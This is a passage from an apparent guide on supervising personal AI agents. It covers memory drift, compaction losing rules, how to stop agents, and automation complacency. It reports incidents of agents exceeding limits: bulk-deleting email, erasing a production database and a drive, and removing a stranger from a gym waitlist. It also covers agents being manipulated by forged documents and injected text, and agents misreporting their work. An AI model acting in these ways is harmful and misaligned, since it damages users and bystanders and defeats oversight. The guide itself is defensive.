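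Claudius followed its rules while only a few colleagues could message it. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another accused Claudius of violating a company rule he had made up and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. At about the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

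After a week, a newer model took over, with a second agent acting as its "CEO". For a while Claudius refused to lower prices. Then the first journalist produced a forged company document and minutes in which a board suspended the CEO's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent gradually drifting from its profit goal over three weeks. In Stern's account, the trial lasted three weeks but the drift was faster. Prices reached zero within days, recovered under the new setup, and then fell to zero again. The journalists were trying to break the agent, and both models are now old. But Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the accumulating conversation made it easier for the model to lose track of its goals, which could affect any long-running agent.

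Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that when the same business ran in the company's own offices, one of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The CEO agent was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

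Someone whose agent sells things online faces a milder version of this pressure. A buyer who gets one concession may ask for another, and the agent then reads its earlier concession as part of the conversation. If software enforces the minimum price, which it did not for Matt Robb, a persistent buyer cannot push the agent below it.

### Why checking single actions misses drift

When users review an approval request or an audit entry, they judge whether one action is acceptable. But an agent can drift into an unacceptable pattern through actions that are each acceptable. Suppose an agent books a hotel each month under a $400 limit, and each booking costs $15 more than the one before. The twelfth booking costs $165 more than the first, but none exceeds the limit, and a user who compares each booking only with the previous one sees a $15 difference.

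*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) calls it compositional drift when reasonable changes add up to behaviour nobody authorised. An automated reviewer that judges each action against the current request is just as likely to miss this drift.

An agent can also drift by no longer doing something it used to do. If it stops asking before it accepts invitations, the user has no request to examine, and the log shows only ordinary acceptances. The user has to remember that the agent used to ask in order to notice the change.

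A good result can also hide a fault. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personalised agents, includes a simulated user who wants deliveries only from merchants rated 4.3 or higher. One memory system failed to retrieve this rule, and the agent ordered from a merchant rated 4.0. The system failed again on a later task, but the agent happened to pick a store rated 4.7, so anyone who checked only that order would have missed the fault.

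### Six causes and their corrections

The pattern of errors often points to the cause.

| Cause | What the user would see | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or stale memory | The same mistake whenever one subject comes up | Correct or delete the entry and any others based on it |
| Piled-up instructions that conflict | The agent follows a rule on some days and breaks it on others | Rewrite the instructions as one short list |
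| Model update | Several unrelated habits change at about the same time, with no change in memory | Adjust the instructions, or return to the old model if the product allows it |
| Pressure from other people | Exceptions that involve particular contacts and keep growing | Enforce the limit in software, or require approval for exceptions |
| Injected text kept in memory | A stored instruction that the user never gave | Delete it, find where it came from, and restore a copy from before it arrived |
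| Change in the user's wishes | The agent behaves as it always has, but the user likes the results less | Update the mandate, the memory and any saved examples |

An agent's memories often go stale without anyone contradicting them. A user might mention cycling to work every day and, months later, mention a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the agent should stop planning bicycle commutes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios of this kind, with three questions about each. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, one wrongly assumed that it did, and one was an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week. The best model tested got 55.2% right. Models have improved since, but the study also found that systems often retrieved the new information and then failed to act on it, a problem users can watch for.

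Other memories are wrong from the start. An agent might offer to decline all future sales pitches without asking, then remember the offer as accepted even though the user moved on without answering. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether agents can tell an ignored proposal from an accepted one. It used 160 scenarios written into simulated histories of 18 sessions over several months. In each pair of tests, the agent should act if the user had accepted the proposal and ask if the user had ignored it. Across four models and several memory systems, the best combination got both tests right in only 23% of pairs.

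More memory sometimes made this worse. When the researchers gave one agent its old proposals without noting whether the user had agreed to them, the share of ignored proposals it carried out rose from 26% to 53%. Adding the user's response to each proposal improved some models' decisions considerably, though they still made many mistakes.

Agents also turn passing remarks into lasting traits. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), assistants wrote notes after a chat in which the user briefly mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms. The remark appeared in 78% to 100% of the notes, depending on the model. It was less clear whether the stored trait changed the assistants' answers, because for most models an earlier chat without the remark had a similar effect. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that repeated summarising can change how strong a preference appears to be, so "prefers trains"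 might become "refuses to fly".

Even an accurate memory can make an agent's work worse if it is irrelevant to the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on professional tasks while giving them irrelevant facts about the user's private life. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels could lead an agent to check a product catalogue quickly instead of thoroughly. These memories made 38% to 83% of the important settings worse, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. A user might notice this drift as a general tendency towards cheaper, faster or less careful choices.

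There is less research on how agents handle accumulated instructions. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites research which found that programming agents broke more structural rules as requirements accumulated. A user might tell a personal agent "no flights before 8 a.m." in January and "always take the cheapest flight" in March. When the cheapest flight leaves at 6 a.m., the agent has to break one of the rules, and which one it breaks may vary from trip to trip.

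There seem to be no direct measurements of how model updates affect personal agents, but comparisons between models suggest that the effect could be large. In the study by Dabas and colleagues, the same memories caused more than twice as much damage in the worst model as in the best. An update may therefore change how an agent handles its old memories, even if the user has changed nothing. Recording the date of every announced update can help users check whether a sudden rise in errors followed one.

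Injected text is harder to recognise than the table suggests, because ordinary conversation can leave similar traces. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated 24-turn conversations with OpenClaw, using four models. They scored the changes in OpenClaw's stored files for weaker confirmation habits, wider use of tools and unchecked autonomy. Routine conversations, with no attacker involved, scored about as high as versions with one injected text. With GPT-5.4, the routine conversations averaged 5.47 and the injected versions 5.54.

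The scores measure what the agent wrote down rather than any harm it later did, and a language model wrote the conversations. Still, the likely mechanism is a familiar one, in which the agent treats a one-time instruction as a general preference. After a user says "just send it" about one message, for example, the agent may store a preference for sending without asking. An entry that loosens the rules needs correcting whether a stranger or the agent produced it.

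When a user's wishes change, the agent may still be following its instructions exactly. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people who use AI companions described outdated memories, such as a cold from weeks earlier. One person preferred that the AI not remember a passing mood at all, but said that "one week is enough" if it had to. Giving temporary facts an expiry date, as with permissions, would prevent some of these problems.

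### Keeping a record to compare with

Nobody seems to have measured how often a personal agent drifts over months of ordinary use. The closest long-term study, *VisionClaw* (2026), followed four of its own researchers as they used OpenClaw through smart glasses in February and March 2026, recording 555 interactions over 55 person-days. At first they mostly asked for things like weather and news, but by the later weeks they were drawing on accumulated notes, email and calendar entries. The agent therefore depended more on its memory over time, but the study didn't measure whether that memory stayed accurate. The review *Voice Agents* (2026) describes an 18-month study of 15 older adults, but that study examined their voice commands for signs of cognitive change and did not test an agent's memory.

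Researchers have measured drift in conversations with real users only within single sessions. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant and found drift in 160 of them. In sessions about physical wellness, the share of the assistant's turns that had drifted rose from 3% at the start to a peak of 38% about two-thirds of the way through. In sessions where people explored their past, the share never exceeded 6%. Because drift varies so much between topics, published averages are of little use to someone who uses a different agent for different tasks. Users need a record of their own agent, which takes four habits to build.

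The best time to save examples of the agent's good behaviour is the first few weeks, when the user is probably still checking closely. Ten examples might be enough if they cover the agent's main tasks. At least one should show the agent asking for approval, and another should show it refusing a request from a stranger. The user should also save dated copies of the agent's instructions and memory somewhere the agent can't edit. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes software that detects drift by comparing an agent's behaviour with good and bad examples, so a few failures are worth keeping too.

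**Repeat a fixed set of test requests.** The Denver user might run these once a month and after every model update:

- Choose between three hotels, using the same saved descriptions each time.
- Draft a reply to a hotel that wants a passport scan by email.
- Draft a reply to a buyer who offers $20 less than the minimum price.
- Plan my commute for this week.

Users should test for drift in a new session, with the agent limited to producing drafts and without permission to send or pay. They should then delete any memories the tests create. Ordinary requests, such as asking for a commute plan, are better tests than "Do you remember that I broke my leg?", since an agent can answer that question correctly and still suggest cycling.

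Answers to the same request vary by chance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that every response to a repeated prompt could be different at a setting that allows some randomness. The user should run each test several times at the start and compare decisions rather than wording. If the agent first refuses the passport scan five times out of five and later only three times out of five, the change is worth investigating.

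When a test fails, the user can temporarily remove a suspect memory and rerun the test. *DriftGuard* (2026) automates this by comparing paired runs to measure how a memory affects the agent's next action. If the tests pass while errors in real work keep rising, the cause is more likely something the tests don't cover, such as a persistent customer or a change in what the user wants.

**Read the memory file.** In OpenClaw, the memory is plain text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a file called MEMORY.md for lasting facts, preferences and decisions, and separate daily logs for running notes. The agent updates its files without being asked, and the owner can edit them directly, according to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026). For each entry, the user checks whether they said it, whether it is still true, whether it applies as widely as it is worded, and whether it lets the agent do more without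 asking. A review in July might find these entries:

| Entry | What is wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Prefers the cheapest option" | The user said this about one flight | Limit it to short flights |
| "Cycles to work" | The user broke a leg in May | "Not cycling; ask again in September" |
| "Decline sales pitches without asking" | The agent suggested this and the user never replied | Delete |
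| "Send all receipts to this address" | The instruction came from a vendor's email | Delete, then check what the agent has sent there |

For the last entry, the user also needs to check the action log. In a post collected by Ma and colleagues, an OpenClaw user described checking the agent's memory and inspecting its tool calls in the same app. Having both in one app makes this kind of comparison easier.

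**Count corrections each week.** The user checks the same number of actions every week, chosen the same way, and records how many needed correcting. After a couple of months this gives a usual error rate. Suppose it is 5% and the user checks 40 actions a week, so that two errors are normal. If errors occur independently, the chance of exactly *k* errors is

C(40, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(40 − *k*)

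where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* actions out of 40. Adding up the chances of zero to five errors gives 98.6%, so there is only about a 1.4% chance of six or more if nothing has changed. The table also shows how often each count would occur if the true error rate had doubled.

| Errors in 40 actions | Chance if the rate is still 5% | Chance if the rate is now 10% |
|---|---|---|
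| 3 or more | 32% | 78% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 58% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1.4% | 21% |

Six errors in a week are a good reason to investigate, but a user who waits for six would miss a doubled error rate in about four weeks out of five. The user would also get false alarms, because an agent that never changed would still have about a 52% chance of reaching six at least once in a year of weekly counts.

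Adding up four weeks of errors works better. With 160 actions and a 5% error rate, the user would expect eight errors, and 15 or more would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the total would reach 15 about 64% of the time. Applying the six-error rule to each week separately would catch the change slightly less often (60%) and raise a false alarm more than three times as often. The weekly count is still useful for sudden changes.

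The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one wrong address in the agent's memory can cause errors in five emails in a day. Those errors share one cause and one correction, so the user should note the cause next to the count. The count will also rise without any drift if the agent starts doing harder work. It includes only the errors the user notices, so it may fall because the user has become less attentive.

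### Correcting the agent so that it lasts

The quickest way to correct the agent is to tell it in conversation, for example, "Don't suggest cycling until my leg has healed." This suits a small mistake in the current task, and can even reverse a wider change for a while. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how 23 models drifted from their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions, and found that restating the intended manner once largely restored it.

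A correction made in conversation may not last, because when the history gets too long, the software replaces older messages with a short summary. This is called compaction. The summary is meant to keep the current task going, so it may leave out a rule from an hour ago. In *Governance Decay*, Chen gives the example of an assistant that must not email anyone outside the company. It refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer, continues with other work until compaction drops the rule, and then sends the contract when the user asks again.

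Chen tested seven models on nine such rules. The models never broke a rule while it was in full view, but they did in 30% of runs after one round of compaction. Violations rose from 0% to 50% for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only six percentage points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not exposing secrets. The summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones kept more of the rules. A private user's corrections are mostly vulnerable too, because they concern personal preferences that a model wouldn't follow by default, such as not flying before 8 a.m.

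Where the rule was stored also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, compaction increased violations by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction in the conversation and by 45 when it was a memory entry. It caused no increase when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software doesn't summarize. Violations also stayed at zero when the software reinserted the rule after every compaction. Users can't always edit the system message, but many products have a field or file for standing instructions that the software loads in each session, and lasting corrections belong there.

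Repeating a correction in the same conversation may also make it less effective. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a user who refuses to write a report and an assistant that acknowledges the refusal but keeps bringing the report up. The paper argues that each refusal adds to the conversation's history about the report and so reinforces the pattern. It presents this as a theory, without measurements, but a user can easily try starting a new session when an agent keeps returning to something they have rejected.

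Editing the memory directly is better for a wrong or outdated fact. The user should also search for related entries, because a note about cycling may have led to others about bike shops, rain gear and leaving home at 7:30. Even a correct entry may not change what the agent does. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) tested an extra step that repairs an agent's draft answer when the user's circumstances have changed. The step raised the score on the *STALE* scenarios only from 0.686 to 0.736 and didn't help on a harder set.

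If the agent breaks a rule on some days and follows it on others, the instructions probably need rewriting. It is better to start again from the mandate than to add another line, even in capital letters. The user can merge duplicates, delete rules for finished tasks and state which rule wins when two conflict. For example, "Take the cheapest flight that leaves after 8 a.m." puts departure time ahead of price. If the agent can edit its own instruction file, the user may want to remove that permission, as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did with its OpenClaw agents' character files to prevent drift.

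The most thorough correction is to reset the agent to an earlier state, and this has to include its memory. Tallam gave an agent new instructions to be concise and decisive, let it build up memories under them, and then restored the original, more careful instructions. A second model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style. The rating was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the new instructions with the accumulated memories, and 5.4 after the original instructions came back. The share of the change that remained was

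(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

so about two-thirds of the shift survived in an agent whose instructions looked exactly as they had before. The experiment used one family of models and five tasks, and the exact figure could easily be different elsewhere. But the cause is simple enough to expect in other agents, since the memories still recorded that the user liked quick, confident answers.

A reset also discards what the agent has correctly learned since the saved copy. If the Denver user restores the April copy in July, the agent forgets the broken leg along with the vendor's instruction about receipts. The user can avoid this by comparing the two versions and keeping the good changes. Xu and colleagues tested software that does something similar, examining each change to the stored files after a conversation and reversing the dangerous ones. The software brought the harm scores in their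 tests close to zero but also reversed many harmless changes.

Resetting the agent's memory or instructions won't restore an old model or stop customers from asking for discounts. Whichever correction the user chooses, they should repeat the failed test in a new session and again a week later. If the agent passes the first time but fails the second, the correction was probably never saved permanently.

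## Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

A user correcting drift has time to look for the cause, but when an agent is deleting email or sending payments, the user has to stop it first. Stopping it can take more than one step.

### Three meanings of "stop"

A user can stop an agent in three ways, but each leaves something that can continue. Ending the running process shuts down the program that chooses and carries out the agent's actions. Withdrawing the agent's credentials blocks its access to an account, for example when the user revokes its token on Google's own page. Cancelling queued actions removes pending work, such as a scheduled task or a bank transfer dated tomorrow.

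| Step | What it halts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | New actions by that program | Other programs it started, schedules that restart it, emails and payments that other companies already hold |
| Withdraw credentials | The agent's further use of that account | Work in other accounts and on the user's own computer |
| Cancel queued actions | Actions that have not started | The current action and any new ones |

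A message telling the agent to stop may not stop it. When a message arrives while OpenClaw is working, the software by default passes it to the model at the next step, and the model may misread or ignore it. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that the software itself treats as a command to end the run, including "stop", "please stop" and "abort". They work only if the message contains nothing else. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so the software would pass it to the model instead of ending the run.

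A listed stop phrase ends the current run but may not stop everything the agent has started. To stop background programs, the documentation tells the user to have the agent run a separate command. Helper agents run in their own sessions, so the user should check that those have ended too. AllThings.How warns that typing "/stop" in the chat ends only the session. To stop OpenClaw's background service, the Gateway, the user has to run "openclaw gateway stop" on the computer. Neither command revokes the agent's access to accounts.

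Queued actions are easy to forget because nothing is visibly happening. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who reached the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and gave it deceptive instructions. Nobody noticed the queued instructions until about $106,200 had left the wallet. In another case, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot did not call back the technicians already on their way.

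### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had run OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The real inbox was much larger, and the software compacted the conversation to make room. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It began deleting emails in bulk without asking.

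Yue first tried to stop the agent from her phone. Her screenshots, which PC Gamer (2026) describes, show that she wrote "do not do that" and then several variations on "stop", but never the word alone. When the deletions continued, she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb", and ended the process there. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to Dataconomy. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports that the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Compaction could remove that promise, as it had removed her instruction.

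These accounts rest on Yue's own posts, and they differ on whether emails were lost. Wang and colleagues call the deletions irreversible, while the database entry describes only an attempt to delete emails. PC Gamer wondered whether the incident was real, because "stop" on its own seemed such an obvious command to try.

Someone replied to Yue on X that "stop" would have worked, though she might have had to repeat it for each queued task. OpenClaw's current list of stop phrases includes "do not do that", the phrase that failed her, so the developers have probably added it since. Users can also change a setting so that any new message ends the current run. That would be useful before a risky job, but even an idle remark would interrupt the work.

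Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, attributes the failure to the jump from a small test list to a full inbox. The toy inbox had shown that the agent could sort mail, but it was probably too small to trigger compaction. A safer next step would have been to let the agent label messages in the real inbox but not delete them.

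Yue might also have stopped the agent faster by revoking its credentials than by running to the computer. If the agent reached the mailbox through a Google token, she could have revoked the token in her phone's browser, and Google would have refused further deletions even while the agent was still running.

### When nobody can react in time

The damage an agent does before the user stops it depends on its speed and on how long the user takes to respond:

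damage = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to reach a control that works)

Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second and the user notices after 30 seconds. If pressing a stop button on the phone takes another 10 seconds, the user loses 80 emails. If the user needs 90 seconds to get to the computer instead, they lose 240. A faster stop control helps a lot here, but it can't help when a single action does all the damage.

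A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, erased the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent needed only one request to the hosting provider, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reproduces the request, a short command containing a token and the identifier of the storage volume to delete. Once the agent had sent it, a stop command could not have prevented the deletion.

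The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, which took effect immediately. Deleting it by hand in Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to reverse the decision. Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway says it keeps disaster backups at another site. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface.

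PocketOS was fortunate that its provider could recover the data, because the backups visible to PocketOS had disappeared along with the database. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss, and a copy stored elsewhere would have shortened the outage. A home user can similarly delay permanent deletion by letting the agent move files to the trash but not empty it.

### Actions that cannot be undone

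Wang and colleagues describe a user who wanted Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache, meaning its temporary files. The agent instead deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In a similar case, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop but couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

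A backup on another drive would have protected both users, but it can't help when an agent discloses data. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent at a financial company that exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The export gave an outsider a copy of the records without deleting the company's own.

Other actions are hard to undo because they affect someone else. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* says the agent got around the gym's restrictions and booked classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The agent tested a method on the person in first place, which removed that person from the waitlist and moved Andrew from fourth to third.

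Andrew asked the agent to put the other customer back, and it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back". The gym's software didn't check who was cancelling a booking, but the agent couldn't use that flaw to restore one. Gym staff could presumably have fixed the list by hand, so a phone call was probably the best repair. Andrew had the agent email the software's provider about the flaw. Some readers doubted the story because he works for a company that sells AI products.

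In response, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, especially those involving other people (ASD, 2026). The first part might not have helped Andrew, since booking a gym class sounds very low-risk, but an approval request before any change to someone else's booking would have helped.

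The customer who lost the place had never used the agent and could not stop it. The same was true of most of the people Chris Boyd's agent messaged. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. In such cases, repair includes telling the people affected what happened, because they may otherwise act on a message the user never meant to send.

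### Choosing what to do after an error

Once the agent has stopped, the user has five options: continue, narrow the task, return to a saved state, restart, or take over by hand. Verí's list of supervision skills has similar options, but it has "escalate" where a private user would usually take over. Nobody seems to have tested which option works best in which situation, but some signs can help the user choose among them.

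| Choice | Signs that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The user understands the error, can reverse it, and finds the rest of the work sound | A calendar entry has the wrong room number |
| Narrow the task | One part keeps failing or goes too far, while the rest is good | The agent compares flights well but tries to book them |
| Return to a saved state | The error has spread to other files or to memory, and a copy from before it exists | A wrong date has changed a month of appointments |
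| Restart | The agent repeats itself or ignores corrections, and little of its work is worth keeping | Three drafts in a row include a paragraph the user rejected |
| Take over by hand | The next step is irreversible, other people are involved, or the cause is unclear | The agent has written to the wrong client |

One correction is usually worth trying before restarting an agent, but each failure is a reason to expect less from the next. Users can be tempted to keep correcting because they have already put time into the session. Suppose a restart takes 30 minutes and a correction takes 5. If the correction has a chance *p* of working, trying it first takes an average of 5 + (1 − *p*) × 30 minutes, which is less than 30 when *p* is above one in six. This calculation applies only to work such as drafts, where a failed correction does no further damage.

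Returning to a saved state restores the user's files or the agent's memory, but it doesn't reverse anything outside them. Suppose the Denver conference moves to 16 March and the agent misreads this as 16 April. It books a hotel for April and moves three appointments. If the user restores the previous day's calendar and agent memory, the hotel still has the April booking, but the agent no longer has any record of it. The user might then pay for two hotels. Before restoring anything, the user should save the action log and list every message, booking and payment since the error. The best repair in this case is to cancel the April hotel by hand, restore the calendar, and start a new session with the correct date.

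Giving the agent more access to repair its own mistake is risky. If the user doesn't yet know why the agent went wrong, the extra access may make the next error worse.

### What experienced users did after failures

*Babysitting AI Agents*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, examined how agents fail their users and what users do about it. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found failures in 4,367 of them and sorted 6,623 instances into 23 categories. The categories fall into seven groups, which give the taxonomy its name, MANDATE.

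| Group | What the agent does | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Gives a false account of its actions, tools, surroundings or sources | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | Exceeds its authority, or asks when it should simply act | 15.7% |
| Social norm violation | Flatters, gives in too easily or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
| Deceptive optimization | Passes a check without achieving the goal | 1.9% |
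| Adherence failure | Departs from instructions or an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Termination and resource failure | Runs on without progress, wastes resources or stops early | 29.0% |
| Exposure of information | Discloses data it should have kept private | 2.5% |

The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. One user wrote that an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. These shares don't show how often agents fail, because they cover only what people chose to post, mostly about coding, and the model missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had checked.

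In July and August 2026, the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, 45% of whom worked in software engineering. Each read scenarios for five of the 23 categories of failure and said whether they had experienced each failure, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious. They generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). This limits what a stop button can do, because users press it only after they notice something.

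One participant compared the agent's changes with the original, discarded them all and redid the repair by hand. This person later began to state the scope explicitly and to check the actual changes instead of the agent's summary. Another stopped the agent, kept its overcomplicated work out of the project and went back to discussing the approach. This participant now sets limits on time and attempts, and requires approval before the agent expands a task. Both threw away work but rated the failures as minor and would delegate again.

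The researchers sorted only the longer-term changes into types. Changing the instructions was the most common, at 36%. People tended to change permissions after an agent exceeded its authority, and to check more by hand after it misreported its work. Those who had experienced a failure favoured new instructions and more checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to change permissions.

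The paper describes the experienced users as more pragmatic. They may also have chosen the easiest change, since a new instruction takes only a minute to write. The survey included only people who still use agents often, so it left out anyone who quit after a bad failure. That may partly explain why people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious.

### What to prepare in advance

A user can prepare for most of these situations in an afternoon, before giving the agent access to anything important:

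- **A tested stop control.** Give the agent a long, harmless job, such as renaming 200 copies of a file one at a time, and stop it from a phone. Check ten minutes later that no more names have changed. OpenClaw users should also practise stopping the Gateway, then run "openclaw gateway probe", which should fail to connect.
- **A second device.** If the agent runs at home, set up a phone or laptop that can log in to that computer from elsewhere. An agent such as Muse runs in its maker's cloud, so switching off a computer at home won't stop it. The second device then needs to be able to open the agent's settings and the connected accounts. Login codes shouldn't go to an inbox the agent can delete from.
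- **Separate backups.** Keep a copy of important files and email where the agent has no access, such as a drive that is normally unplugged. Restore a few files from it to make sure it works.
- **Spending caps.** Give the agent its own card, and have the bank limit both single payments and the monthly total.
- **A list of connected accounts.** For each account, write down where to revoke the agent's access and where to find scheduled emails, payments or tasks. Put the accounts where it could do the most harm first, and keep a copy on paper.

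## Learning, keeping and teaching the skills

A user can set up backups and a stop control in an afternoon, but learning when to check the agent's work closely and when to step in takes longer. Users may not learn this even after months with a good agent, because an agent that rarely fails gives them little practice at catching failures.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest record of how supervision changes with experience. It compares Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025 by the number of sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when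 it stops), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic thinks this mostly reflects better-targeted supervision. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step instead. Once they let the agent run, they step in when something looks wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

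The same figures also fit growing complacency. People may let the agent act without approval because nothing bad has happened yet, and interrupt more only because they now give it harder work. For example, a new user's agent might need correcting in 6 turns out of 100, and the user might interrupt in 5 of those. A year later, with harder tasks, 15 turns out of 100 might need correcting, and the user might interrupt in 9 of them. Interruptions would have nearly doubled, but the share of problems the user catches would have fallen from 83% to 60%. If only 10 turns had needed correcting, the same 9 interruptions would have raised that share to 90%.

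Usage data can't separate these cases because it counts interruptions but not the occasions when one was needed. Some of the change may also just reflect users finding the setting, since Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Users who disliked giving the agent more freedom may have left before their 750th session. Nearly all of the work was programming, where tests can catch mistakes that nobody was watching for.

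Experiments with planted errors give less reason for optimism. In a coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents were no better than others at fixing hidden defects, but a recent failure seemed to matter. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. A single good result may have been enough to make people less careful, but those groups contained only 12 and 6 people, and the tasks differed, although the gap remained after adjustment for difficulty.

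People are also poor judges of how much they have gained from experience. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* cites a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes how designers automate routine work and leave a person to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But the routine work had kept that person in practice. The failures that remain tend to be unusual, so the person needs more skill than before and has had less chance to maintain it. They also have to watch a system that rarely fails, which people do badly. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did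 worse than people with no aid.

A better agent can make its user a worse supervisor. A user who reads ten actions a day from an agent that gets one in 200 wrong will come across an error about every 20 days. If the agent improves to one in 2,000, this will happen less than twice a year. The user is much better off overall, but gets almost no practice at catching errors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It distinguishes losing a skill from losing awareness of the situation. Losing awareness is probably the bigger problem for the user of a personal agent. Someone who hasn't opened their inbox for three months can still read an email, but they may not know that their plumber has retired, and so have no reason to question an invoice from him.

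How much skill people lose is less certain. The paper relies heavily on studies of chatbots and on users' own accounts, such as complaints that supervising a coding agent is stultifying. The best evidence comes from a study, cited in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but then did 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. Critics reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. According to the paper, authorising a series of actions by an agent takes much more attention than evaluating what a search engine returns. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

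### From trained operators to private users

Bainbridge wrote about industrial operators, and much of the later research concerns pilots. Both groups have training, shifts and an employer who notices mistakes, so the findings might not apply to a private user.

Complacency about automation doesn't depend on a professional setting, and a private user has nobody to notice it developing. In May 2016, for example, a private car owner died in Florida when his Tesla hit a truck crossing the road. His hands had been off the wheel for most of the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had let him disengage from driving for long periods.

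The comparison works less well for timing. The driver had seconds to react, whereas someone whose agent drafts replies overnight can read them in the morning. Constant vigilance matters much less if the user arranges the work so that checking can wait. Skill loss also differs, because the driver already knew how to drive, while many users have never known what an access token permits and have to learn that part of the job from scratch.

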